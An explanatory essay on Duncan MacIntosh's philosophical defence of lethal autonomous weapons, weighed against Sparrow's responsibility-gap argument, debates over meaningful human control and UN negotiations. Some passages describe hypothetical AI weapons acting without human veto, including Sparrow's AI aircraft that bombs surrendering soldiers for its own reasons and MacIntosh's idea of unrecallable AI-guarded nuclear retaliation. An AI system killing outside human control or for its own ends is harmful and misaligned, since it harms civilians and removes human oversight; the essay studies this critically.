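# Duncan MacIntosh on banning lethal autonomous weapons

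## Autonomous weapons and what MacIntosh defends

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that more than a dozen countries are working on advanced versions for land, sea and air, and that armies already use some in current wars. The United Nations has hosted talks on a treaty since 2014. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no operator able to control them. Moffett (2026) recounts in *Faster, not wiser* that their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters. One misjudged its flight path and killed three people running for shelter. Moffett counts this as the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, although the civilians were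 not the target.

Duncan MacIntosh, a professor of philosophy at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, defends lethal autonomous weapons, though not every use of them. MacIntosh argues that in many situations a morally careful commander may, and sometimes must, activate such a weapon and leave the final decision to it. MacIntosh also argues that respect for law is itself a reason to hand legal decisions to machines.

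Three positions oppose this. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty because it holds that machine killing offends human dignity, makes wars easier to start and leaves nobody accountable. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the Campaign and its allies first asked for a total ban, then for a ban on offensive weapons only, and now ask for a rule that humans keep "meaningful" control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when such a weapon commits what would ordinarily be a war crime, neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly answer for it. He concludes that it is wrong to send these weapons to war. Advocates of meaningful human control want people to keep real, informed control over individual attacks. Nathan Wood traces the standard wording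 to the campaign group Article 36 in 2013 and to Heather Roff and Richard Moyes in 2016.

MacIntosh responds directly to two defenders of human control. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, wants human control written into law, and Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, holds that a human must decide close to the moment of killing. MacIntosh's three main texts do not mention Sparrow or the Campaign, although MacIntosh debated the roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey in 2018. Any reply to Sparrow or the Campaign must therefore be reconstructed from what MacIntosh says to others.

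### Loops, fire-and-forget weapons and the rules of war

Writers on autonomous weapons sort them by a person's role in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person vetoes. With the human out of the loop, no one approves or vetoes the attack. MacIntosh notes that a human can be out of the loop to different degrees. A commander may decide that someone has to die and leave the killing to a machine, or may let the machine decide whether anyone has to die.

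MacIntosh's favoured term is "fire-and-forget", which he applies to any weapon that nobody reconsiders after activation. Autonomous weapons are one kind, and landmines are another. The think tank CNAS (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for munitions that complete an attack by themselves after a human operator fires them. The US Department of Defense classes such a munition as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target, as the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* explains. MacIntosh's broad usage helps his defence, because nearly everyone accepts some weapons that nobody can call back, such as bullets. But it also groups missiles whose operators have chosen the target with machines that choose their own targets, and many critics object only to the machines.

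Under the law of war, anyone using a weapon must meet certain tests. Necessity permits violence only in pursuit of an important military objective. Proportionality forbids harm that is excessive relative to that objective. In applying this test, the law counts expected harm to civilians, while MacIntosh speaks of violence in general. Distinction, as *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* sets it out, requires attackers to tell legitimate targets, which are military objects and active combatants, from civilians, civilian objects and combatants who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds, capture or surrender).

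MacIntosh calls this last rule "distinctness" and explains it as the principle that an attacker should target combatants before civilians. That is looser than the law, which forbids targeting civilians at all. MacIntosh mostly reasons with a separate moral idea, that of being liable to be killed, which means having no moral claim against being killed because of what one does or threatens. The difference between MacIntosh's rule and the law matters in one of the paper's examples, a device with orders to kill everything in a region that contains only enemies who need killing. The looser rule raises no difficulty there because no civilian is at risk. But the law protects a soldier in that region who surrenders, so the device would have to recognise the surrender.

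These rules all govern fighting that has already begun. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) asks whether a machine could satisfy the separate rules on when a war may start, giving as the reason that other writers have paid this question less attention.

### A draft, an article and a chapter

MacIntosh's views first appear in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (MacIntosh 2014), a conference draft dated 17 November 2014 and written for a meeting on the ethics of autonomous weapons at the University of Pennsylvania Law School. The draft contains early versions of nearly everything that followed. It argues that law itself calls for automation, lists situations in which nobody should reconsider a weapon once it has been launched, and replies to the charge that death by robot is undignified. A long political section discusses whether the weapons would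 spread dangerously or make war too easy.

MacIntosh did not publish the political part with the rest, but moved it into a companion paper, "Autonomous Weapons and the Proper Character of War and Conflict", which the 2021 chapter still lists as unpublished. The main source for MacIntosh's answers to the Campaign's worries about easy wars and the spread of weapons is therefore a draft. Some of its passages are startling, including one in which MacIntosh recommends letting civilians own autonomous weapons so that they can bring down dictators.

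MacIntosh expands the legal argument in a law journal article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). He also says more about what law is and asks what a machine would need to be a moral agent and answer for its own acts.

MacIntosh's *Fire and Forget* (2021) keeps the list of situations and the reply on dignity, and adds cases. As an alternative to meaningful human control, it proposes that what matters is that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever decides. The chapter opens *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which MacIntosh edited with Jai Galliott, who has taught ethics to Australian military cadets, and the law professor Jens David Ohlin. In its description of the book, the publisher complains that the public has had "a heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots" and promises to restore some balance. The editors' introduction is titled "An Effort to Balance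 the Lopsided Autonomous Weapons Debate". MacIntosh's chapter is in a part called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", but the book as a whole is more mixed and includes a chapter on humanitarian arguments for arms control and a full part on developing meaningful human control.

The chapter reflects MacIntosh's older interest in the theory of rational choice, particularly a puzzle about threats. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of whatever it values in an enemy attack, and another 50 if it retaliated. If it makes no threat, the attack comes and it loses 100. If it commits itself to retaliate and the enemy believes it, the chance of attack falls to one in ten, and the expected loss is a tenth of 150, or 15. Making the commitment is clearly better, but if the attack comes anyway, keeping it raises the country's loss from 100 to 150.

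The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that a rational agent carries out a deterrent threat even after deterrence has failed. On this view, one judges an act by the advantages of the strategy that dictates it, since an agent who judged each act separately could never have those advantages. MacIntosh grants that many philosophers reject this and fairly states their objection that there seems to be no reason to carry out the threat once deterrence has failed and no later enemy will be watching. In MacIntosh's own variant, adopting a strategy changes what an agent wants, so that carrying out the threat later no longer goes against what the agent cares about. This explains how someone could follow through without inner conflict, but it does not show that the new desire is a good one to act on once deterrence has failed.

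A weapon that nobody can recall carries out an earlier decision mechanically, as Gauthier's agent does through resolve. Several of MacIntosh's cases against late reconsideration rely on this similarity.

### Why the rule of law might call for machines

The 2016 article's central argument is short enough to set out in steps.

1. The rule of law aims to have people live by principles, impartially, to the benefit of all.
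2. The humans who administer and enforce law are partial, biased and weak-willed. They tire, and they cannot work out everything their principles imply.
3. Engineers could build machines without those failings.
4. So the values behind the rule of law require people to automate law, including the law of war, as far as possible.

The article applies the conclusion to formulating, administering and enforcing law, while the 2021 chapter's summary of the argument mentions only administering and enforcing it.

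MacIntosh gives the example of an outside power that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies, after years of religious conflict, would use the weapons for revenge as well as for victory. If the outside power instead used autonomous weapons it had programmed itself, they might fight with more restraint, spare more lives and leave a better chance of peace.

MacIntosh answers the objection that no machine could master all of law and morality by arguing that no human has to either. Legislators make law, judges interpret it, police arrest people for apparent breaches of it, and a private has fewer responsibilities than a corporal. Each person needs to be competent only in their own role, and people tolerate some error in every role. A machine would therefore be acceptable in any of these roles if it did the job at least as well as a fallible human, provided the system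 as a whole met a similar standard. This is sensible, but it supports only permitting automation where machines have proved themselves, whereas step 4 makes automation a requirement.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and MacIntosh concedes that the hardest things to automate here are the low-level skills that humans share with animals, such as recognising objects and being aware of one's surroundings. The "higher" work of applying rules is easier, and MacIntosh suggests that a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier. Machine vision has improved enormously since 2016, but this order of difficulty is awkward for a defence of weapons. A tax program receives its facts as entries on a form, whereas a weapon has to find out for itself whether the figure in a doorway is holding a rifle or a broom before it can apply the rule of distinction. On Moffett's account, the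 drone's error in Zaporizhzhia concerned its flight path, which makes it an error of this lower kind.

Programmers are as fallible as anyone, but MacIntosh argues that they work under better conditions than soldiers or police officers do. They can write the program at leisure, away from the pressure of real events. Colleagues, legislators and judges can check it, overseers can examine it for bias, and groups with different perspectives can give their views. MacIntosh hopes this would produce a device immune to human frailty at the moment of decision.

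This is a good answer for written rules, because a committee has time to debate them that a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint does not. It is weaker for military programs, which governments often keep secret and seldom discuss with the people likely to be shot at. It is weaker still for machines that learn. Elsewhere in the same article, MacIntosh proposes that if nobody can write morality down as a program, engineers could expose a machine to human moral reflexes and let it copy them. If those humans are partial, the machine may well copy their partiality, and then step 3 fails. Reviewers also can't read a trained system line by line as they would a statute.

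MacIntosh also raises a deeper difficulty, which is that the argument may rest on a false idea of what law is. On what the article calls the rote conception, law is the literal, unbiased application of unambiguous rules, a task well suited to machines. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing debate in which people propose rules, interpret inherently ambiguous wording, and dispute how it applies to the case in hand. If the deliberation conception is right, the argument in its simple form applies only to areas of law that rules almost completely settle, and MacIntosh's examples are parking enforcement and income tax. Even on the rote conception, knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and no further law settles when. A machine that took a full part in law would therefore need moral judgement.

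MacIntosh then tries to widen his narrowed conclusion by arguing that good legal judgement is easier to imitate than people suppose. He describes a machine that picks at random one of the readings of the law put forward by the parties to a case, then searches past decisions for statements that support it. If it finds none, it tries another reading. Once it finds support, it issues the verdict with an argument attached. MacIntosh says that people who did not know how the machine reached its verdict might find it perfectly respectable, because "good enough is all that law ever is."

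Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that following abstract rules is far more demanding than it looks because there are many kinds of rules, words change meaning with context, and applying a rule can require reasoning about the whole situation. Another problem is that MacIntosh's random judge, though impartial in the sense that it favours nobody, can decide two identical cases differently. Treating like cases alike is a large part of what people want from the rule of law. A litigant might accept inconsistency in a boundary dispute, but it is much harder to accept when the disputed word is "proportionate" and the decision leads to an air strike.

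### The ideal deployer

The 2021 chapter needs less from machines, because it puts a good person at the start of the process. Throughout, MacIntosh assumes that whoever decides to activate the weapon is rational, has morally approvable goals all things considered, and acts so as to maximise moral expected utility. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*, that quantity is

$$\mathrm{MEU}(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,V(o),$$

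where *P* is the probability of the outcome if one does the act and *V* is its moral value. The deployer uses the best information available, considers how the weapon is likely to behave given its design and surroundings, and bears in mind whether it will respect the laws of war and spare those who are not liable to harm.

In the chapter's first group of cases, MacIntosh stipulates that being ready to reconsider would lower moral expected utility. If the deployer maximises moral expected utility, and maximising it is the right thing to do, it follows almost by definition that she should launch the weapon and not reconsider. Such cases are enough to refute the claim that a human must always decide at the last moment. MacIntosh claims little more than that in the abstract of the chapter, which appears in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where he says that the moral use of force is possible without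 a human decision close to the act. The cases give much less guidance on whether states should permit the weapons. People who draft treaties or make procurement decisions have to account for careless, frightened and cruel commanders, and MacIntosh doesn't estimate how often real deployers resemble the one he describes.

The 2014 draft makes the same assumption about the deployer, but its epilogue openly adds a condition about the real world. MacIntosh imagines a machine that kills only those unjust aggressors whom nothing else can stop, imprisons those whom prison can stop, and meets everyone else's grievances with work, apology, redress and education. No such machine exists, so people have to do its work themselves. In a sentence with no counterpart in the 2021 chapter, MacIntosh writes of the whole defence, "I would take it all back", if not for the belief that the weapons would mostly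 be in the hands of people whose society acts as the rest of that machine would.

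## Human control and control by morality

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaigner's phrase. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted any ban to centre on human control "over individual attacks" but, as Wood (2026) complains, said little about what such control would involve. This vagueness probably helped the phrase to spread. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives its "constructive ambiguity" as one reason governments showed more interest in it than in a ban.

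Moyes supplied more detail with the Oxford researcher Heather Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates. The paper starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, is not in control. Human control therefore requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings. It also requires timely human action, the potential for timely intervention, and people who will answer for what happens. Roff and Moyes interpret the intervention requirement broadly. They allow "another system, process, or human" to intervene, and their "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds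 to days, though they also want some identifiable person to be able to step in.

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, identify three functions of human control. The human should be a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians; an "accountability attractor", whom a court can hold criminally responsible if an attack by the weapon breaks the law; and a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent and not an artefact makes decisions about people's lives. How much control this requires depends on the weapon. A supervisor with a veto may be enough for a shield against incoming missiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Amoroso and Tamburrini would set a stricter default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

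The most exact version comes from two philosophers at Delft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt a theory of moral responsibility on which a person controls an act if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They turn this into two conditions, both necessary:

- Tracking: the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.
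- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have, and can understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background rather than by tracking wolves. Tracing applies to a drunk driver, who is in no state to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of an earlier decision to drink. Control of a weapon fails this condition if the programmers know its limits but consider its use someone else's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility without understanding those limits.

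UN negotiators have dropped the word "meaningful". In the December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the clause on control begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last session, in September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it understood the phrase to set no new legal standard and not to require "constant direct human control". The adopted report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. However, it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the terms closest to what Roff and Moyes and the Delft philosophers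 had in mind, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records. The report is not binding, because the November conference that received it ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

### The last moment for reconsideration

O'Connell and Asaro want more than most of these versions require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say both insist that a human operator make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. As MacIntosh presents it, O'Connell's argument is that the moment before a weapon strikes is the last chance for anyone to reconsider, so having no human decide then abdicates moral and legal responsibility for the death. MacIntosh compares this last chance to the final telephone call to a governor who might stay an execution.

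Asaro argues from public morality. Law, including the law of war, must respect moral expectations that legislators have not yet written into it. The public expects meaningful human control of weapons, so states should write that expectation into law. (Asaro also suspects that human dignity requires it.)

MacIntosh replies by asking us to choose who will control a killing: a morally bad human who will kill someone who does not deserve it, or a morally good robot that will kill only someone who does. He thinks anyone would pick the robot, so he requires only that the right thing happen, which he calls "meaningful moral control".

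This example has some force against Asaro, whose argument depends on what the public expects. If people would prefer the good robot, their expectation of human control is conditional. But people can prefer a good robot to a murderer and still want humans to control the weapons that armies buy. MacIntosh offers no evidence about public opinion. The example also doesn't answer O'Connell, whose argument is about who takes responsibility for a death, not who dies.

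MacIntosh then divides the demand for a late human decision into three questions: whether anyone should revisit the decision when a weapon is about to kill, whether they should reverse it, and whether a human or the weapon itself should do so. With a list of cases, he aims to show that revisiting the decision can have serious downsides, whereas people tend to assume that it has no downside and may prevent a mistake.

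### Reasons not to reconsider

In some of the cases, a commander expects to think most clearly at launch, before the confusion of battle and temptations she already knows she should resist, so she does best to make a plan and stick to it. In others, she may foresee that the immediate horror will make her forget the long-term benefit. MacIntosh's example is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, on the traditional account that it saved more lives than it took, which he admits historians contest. This reasoning suits a missile that lands within minutes better than a weapon that searches for hours, because six hours into the search the commander may know much that she did not know at launch.

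The cases about commitment and deterrence develop MacIntosh's older work on threats. A reader who thinks it irrational to carry out a threat that has failed can still accept automating the threat. It may be rational to build a machine that will retaliate no matter what, since the enemy then has no reason to doubt the threat. MacIntosh extends this to threats that would be monstrous to carry out, such as massive nuclear retaliation, and suggests that a very sophisticated artificial intelligence might guard such a weapon better than people could. The threat must be likely to do great good, and accidental or corrupt use must be extremely unlikely. That last condition is very hard to verify for a machine that would face only one real test. Most autonomous weapons also do not work by deterrence. A drone that hunts for vehicles, for example, gains little if the enemy knows that nobody can call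 it back.

Nobody can recall a bullet, so a rule requiring reconsideration at the point of killing would forbid guns. Engineers could make other weapons recallable, but only by adding a radio link that an enemy might hack and use for evil. This practical argument does not depend on any theory of rational commitment.

MacIntosh also wants to spare the human's conscience. If some people must die so that many others may live, and whoever kills them will suffer crippling trauma or become coarser and more likely to do wrong later, MacIntosh thinks a machine should do it. Commanders already leave detailed decisions about killing to subordinates, partly for this reason, and a machine has no conscience to damage. MacIntosh also compares throwing a grenade into a room with rushing around the room at superhuman speed, choosing which piece of shrapnel to push into whom. The injuries are the same, but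 the deliberate selection seems worse, so a randomising weapon may be less bad when no target deserves death more than another. However, distress also stops people from killing needlessly. MacIntosh stipulates that the killing is unquestionably necessary, which leaves out the situations in which a troubled conscience would be useful.

Finally, machines may be more precise or faster. If an operator had to approve each shot, the weapon would kill fewer of the people it should kill and spare fewer of those it should spare. A pause for a veto would have a similar effect. MacIntosh imagines a system defending an aircraft carrier that fires at anything large, fast and close that does not identify itself as civilian, and a weapon that uses metal detectors to find who is armed "and is therefore a genuine threat". The carrier example is plausible, but the metal detector example is not, because a shepherd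 may own a rifle without being a threat. MacIntosh even allows engineers to train a robot's moral judgment in live battle, if the need is urgent and the lessons, copied into other robots, would do enough good later. Wood, who also defends autonomous weapons, rules out systems that learn in the field.

### New facts and new scruples

MacIntosh concedes that a commander who discovers mid-mission that she was wrong about the facts may have to reconsider, and perhaps abort. Learning that many more people will die than she predicted is a reason to stop, but feeling compassion that she expected and decided in advance to override is not. If she cannot recall the weapon but it will take a long time to arrive, she may even have a duty to warn the target.

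The concession is in tension with the argument about hacking. A commander can act on new facts only if she can still communicate with the weapon, and an enemy might exploit the same link. Designers have to decide whether to include that link before anyone knows which danger will arise.

A subtler worry comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, as MacIntosh reads her. Autonomous weapons would keep people from learning how bad a death is by having to face the killing themselves. Someone may plan a killing because she thinks justice requires it, then find that she cannot go through with it and decide that justice requires mercy. She has no new information about the number of deaths, but she has learned that any death is worse than she had thought.

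MacIntosh accepts that people learn from some acts in this way. For those acts, he thinks engineers should keep the weapon recallable or build it to learn and abort by itself. But someone who already knows the horror of killing may have no evidence that she will learn anything more on this occasion. The mere possibility of learning more can't be a reason to wait, since it would be a reason to wait for ever. She can also learn afterwards, by surveying the scene, studying film of the attack and interviewing witnesses and relatives.

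That answers the claim that every killing needs a pause for moral discovery. It is less reassuring about who decides which killings need one, because the people whose moral judgment most needs correcting are often the most confident in it. Learning afterwards doesn't help the people already killed.

### The cost of a recall link

An example with invented numbers illustrates MacIntosh's reasoning. A strike has a 90% chance of saving 100 people and a 10% chance of killing 10 civilians and saving nobody. Each life counts as one unit. Adding a radio link lets an operator call the weapon off. The operator catches half of the bad strikes but wrongly aborts 15% of the good ones, and there is a 1% risk that an enemy hacks the link and kills 200 people. In a second strike, good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the bad one kills 60 civilians, and the operator catches 80% of bad strikes.

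| | First strike | Second strike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | +90 | +50 |
| Expected civilian deaths | −1 | −30 |
| **Value without recall** | **89** | **20** |
| Bad strikes caught | +0.5 | +24 |
| Good strikes wrongly aborted | −13.5 | −7.5 |
| Risk of a hack | −2 | −2 |
| **Value with recall** | **74** | **34.5** |

In general, let *p* be the chance of a bad strike, *L* the lives it costs, *G* the lives a good strike saves, *c* the share of bad strikes the operator catches, *f* the share of good ones she wrongly aborts, and *H* the expected loss from hacking. The link is worth having when

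$$c\,p\,L > f\,(1-p)\,G + H.$$

For the first strike, the link would not be justified even if the operator never aborted wrongly, because the risk of a hack outweighs the harm she could prevent by catching half the bad cases. For the second, the link's benefit outweighs its risk once she catches about a third of the bad cases.

On MacIntosh's view, human control is required only when it gives the better expected outcome, as it does for the second strike. O'Connell would require it for both. The answer in this example also depends heavily on guesses. If half of the wrongly aborted missions could fly the next day with the same result, the expected loss from false alarms would halve. The calculation also assumes that each civilian the attacker kills exactly cancels one person the attacker saves. By this count, the second strike is worth launching even without a link, despite an even chance of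 killing 60 civilians, though many people who accept some civilian deaths in war would refuse to launch it.

### What the good robot proves

The bad human in MacIntosh's example shows that human control does not guarantee good conduct. Advocates of human control already agree, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say that it offers no safeguard against evil controllers and call it necessary but not sufficient. To show that human control is unnecessary, MacIntosh needs the other half of the example, the robot that kills only those who deserve it, but he simply stipulates that the robot is good.

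Somebody has to find out that the robot is good. If a person tested it, understood its limits and sent it because it would kill only the right people, then a human controls the killing in the tracing sense, and the example is not a case of morality without human control. If nobody did this, choosing the robot is a gamble, and it is no longer obvious that anyone would choose it. The example does refute the view that any human decision is better than any machine decision, but this is a limited result. A rule requiring human control can be a good rule for armies that cannot tell good robots from bad ones, even if it gives the wrong answer in an imaginary case.

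The example also assumes that one can compare humans and machines as killers. Kevin Jon Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison and treats it as an empirical question. He argues that using an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation is permissible only if it can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it must show this. Heller thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city.

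Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject this kind of comparison as unproductive. They argue that Heller lists the biases of soldiers as an engineer might list the faults of a robot, which favours the machine from the start. They hold that killing has a moral meaning only humans can understand, and that the law of war developed around flawed human agents. They also argue that any comparison must consider the machines as they are now, and cite a targeting system whose human operators may approve up to 80 targets an hour.

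Heller points out that these objections differ in kind. Someone who thinks machines perform badly should change their mind if the machines improve, while someone who rejects the comparison itself must oppose autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians. This is a fair challenge, and a hard one for Schwarz and Renic, who accept that their objection is categorical. Heller is less convincing when he treats much of the law as a matter of recognising objects. Surrender usually has a visible sign, such as raised hands, but he grants that some cases, such as two boys with toy guns, need human judgment. Marta Bo, another critic he answers, notes the lack of good statistics on soldiers' targeting errors, which makes Heller's test hard to apply.

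Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest comparing soldiers and machines acting alone with machines under human supervision. Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall may make some that no soldier would. Image-recognition systems, for example, have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Those examples are old, but if people and machines make different errors, a machine with a human supervisor may do better than either alone. MacIntosh's cases about speed and clumsy operators give reasons to doubt this for some weapons, but they do not settle the question for weapons in general. His comparison of a good robot with a bad human also leaves out the combination of the two.

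### Tracking without tracing

Control by morality resembles the Delft tracking condition without the tracing condition. MacIntosh wants the killing to respond to moral reasons, but does not require any human to understand how it does so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, require a response to the reasons of the relevant humans, which may be wicked. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both of their conditions, and so have human control, even though the attack is not under the control of morality.

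Most of MacIntosh's cases, though, largely meet the tracing condition. The ideal deployer considers how the weapon is likely to behave before she activates it, which is much of what tracing requires. She does not have to watch the weapon strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the demand for a decision close to the time of the strike, since people can control events that are distant in space and time. But they doubt whether real commanders will understand the weapon's software, its legal competence and its vulnerability to tampering well enough to meet the condition.

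Wood goes further and argues that some weapons can be under meaningful human control with no human in or on the loop. A commander can limit a weapon's range, its operating time, the area it searches and the sensor readings it needs before it fires. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night when farmers aren't working. It then extends her will, much as a grenade does, even though she cannot say exactly what it will hit. Wood calls the demand for direct control over every attack a "ban in disguise" that would also outlaw missile defences few people object to.

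Wood and MacIntosh would therefore approve many of the same launches, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wood drops tracking, arguing that no law requires a weapon to respond to moral reasons, but keeps something like tracing, since the person who launches the weapon must understand it. MacIntosh wants the weapon to respond to moral reasons and would give up the requirement that a human understand it. They disagree about machines that decide for themselves whether anyone has to die. MacIntosh would welcome such a machine if its judgment were good enough, whereas Wood denies that machines decide anything and wants a human to have set the limits.

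These writers all disagree about weapons that search for a long time. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar to destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school in that time. They conclude that control at the planning stage is not enough where civilians may be present. Wood would respond by restricting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter flight, while MacIntosh would want to know whether a recall link would save more lives than it lost.

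## Responsibility for killings by machines

If a weapon that has been searching alone for hours kills people it should have spared, somebody ought to be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that once weapons are autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be held responsible. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. It attacks for bad reasons, not because it has mistaken the soldiers for anyone else or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps prisoners are expensive to guard, or the bombing will frighten other enemy troops. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

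The argument goes as follows.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills unjustly, it is unfair to hold the programmers responsible.
3. It is also unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases step 1 mainly on respect, a theme he returned to in *Robots and respect* (2016). He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow grants that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death. He objects to weapons that by their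 nature make such deaths typical.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that act on something like beliefs, desires and values of their own, and revise them through experience. Their behaviour would be partly unpredictable but not random. The argument does not apply to every weapon MacIntosh calls fire-and-forget. Sparrow thinks homing torpedoes and cruise missiles raise no questions that other long-range weapons don't.

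Programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. The more a machine learns for itself, the less its makers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares these makers to parents, whom nobody holds responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow replies that this treats a "smart" weapon as merely an inaccurate one, although armies want it because it should hit the right targets more reliably. He says the weapon differs from artillery because it chooses its targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. He admits that the sense in which the machine "could" choose otherwise remains somewhat mysterious,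 which is a serious weakness because step 3 depends on it. If the machine's choice is only the output of a complicated program, the comparison with artillery looks much stronger.

### Punishing a machine

Sparrow's case for step 4 starts from the idea that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it. But Sparrow says that on the most plausible theories, punishment has to make the offender suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in the right way. Stopping a robot from playing chess online in its spare time, for example, would not make it suffer in a sense that would satisfy a victim's family. The robot would have to suffer in such a way that, if it later proved innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it.

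A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. That would defeat one of the main reasons for building it, which was to fight without risking soldiers' lives.

Sparrow sees a grey area between simple tools and moral persons, which child soldiers already occupy. A child can make decisions that a commander does not control, but does not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. This is true even of a child assassin who is more likely than a bomb to kill the right person. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to enter the same grey area and stay there for the foreseeable future.

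An army could still declare that the commanding officer is responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow's final conclusion allows for this, because he holds that using the weapon is unfair either to the people it kills, if nobody is responsible, or to the officer, if she takes the blame for something she could not control.

Keeping a human in the loop does not entirely solve the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves. This is why the tracing condition requires someone to understand the system as well as approve its use.

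### Delegation and command

MacIntosh does not discuss Sparrow, so his reply has to be reconstructed. He would begin by agreeing with step 4, at least for present machines. In the 2014 draft, he says that a device can answer for its acts in place of its makers or deployers only when it can genuinely choose its own ends. It would have to be a full moral agent, able to justify its choices and to learn from other moral agents. It would also have to know what suffering is like, so that it could refrain from an act because of how it would feel to the victim.

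In the 2016 article, MacIntosh wavers on the last requirement. He suggests that a machine without feelings might manage with a substitute for sympathy, which would make it less likely to adopt a goal the more that goal would obstruct other people's goals. But he then points out that nobody, including the machine, would mind if it failed to achieve its goal, and that it would have no stake in the rules that moral agents make together. He concludes that a full moral agent "must care".

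Sparrow and MacIntosh both connect responsibility with the capacity to suffer, Sparrow because he thinks suffering makes punishment possible, and MacIntosh because he thinks it gives an agent sympathy and a stake in morality. Both also see that a machine with this capacity would be awkward to own. MacIntosh worries that such machines would have rights, perhaps including the right to vote, and could be manufactured in large numbers.

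They disagree about steps 2 and 3. MacIntosh's condition for holding a device accountable implies that its makers and deployers remain accountable until it is a full moral agent. He sees little that is philosophically new in this, because sending out a robot is much like sending out a soldier or a police officer, whom nobody directly controls either. He adds in the 2021 chapter that commanders who leave killing to subordinates cannot say in advance who will die, how or when.

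This comparison is flawed because a subordinate, unlike a machine, is a moral agent. If a corporal shoots a prisoner, a court can try the corporal. The commander's lack of control therefore leaves no gap in responsibility, but replacing the corporal with a machine removes the person who can answer for the killing. Military delegation shows that a commander may give up control, but not that someone is still responsible when the commander delegates to a machine.

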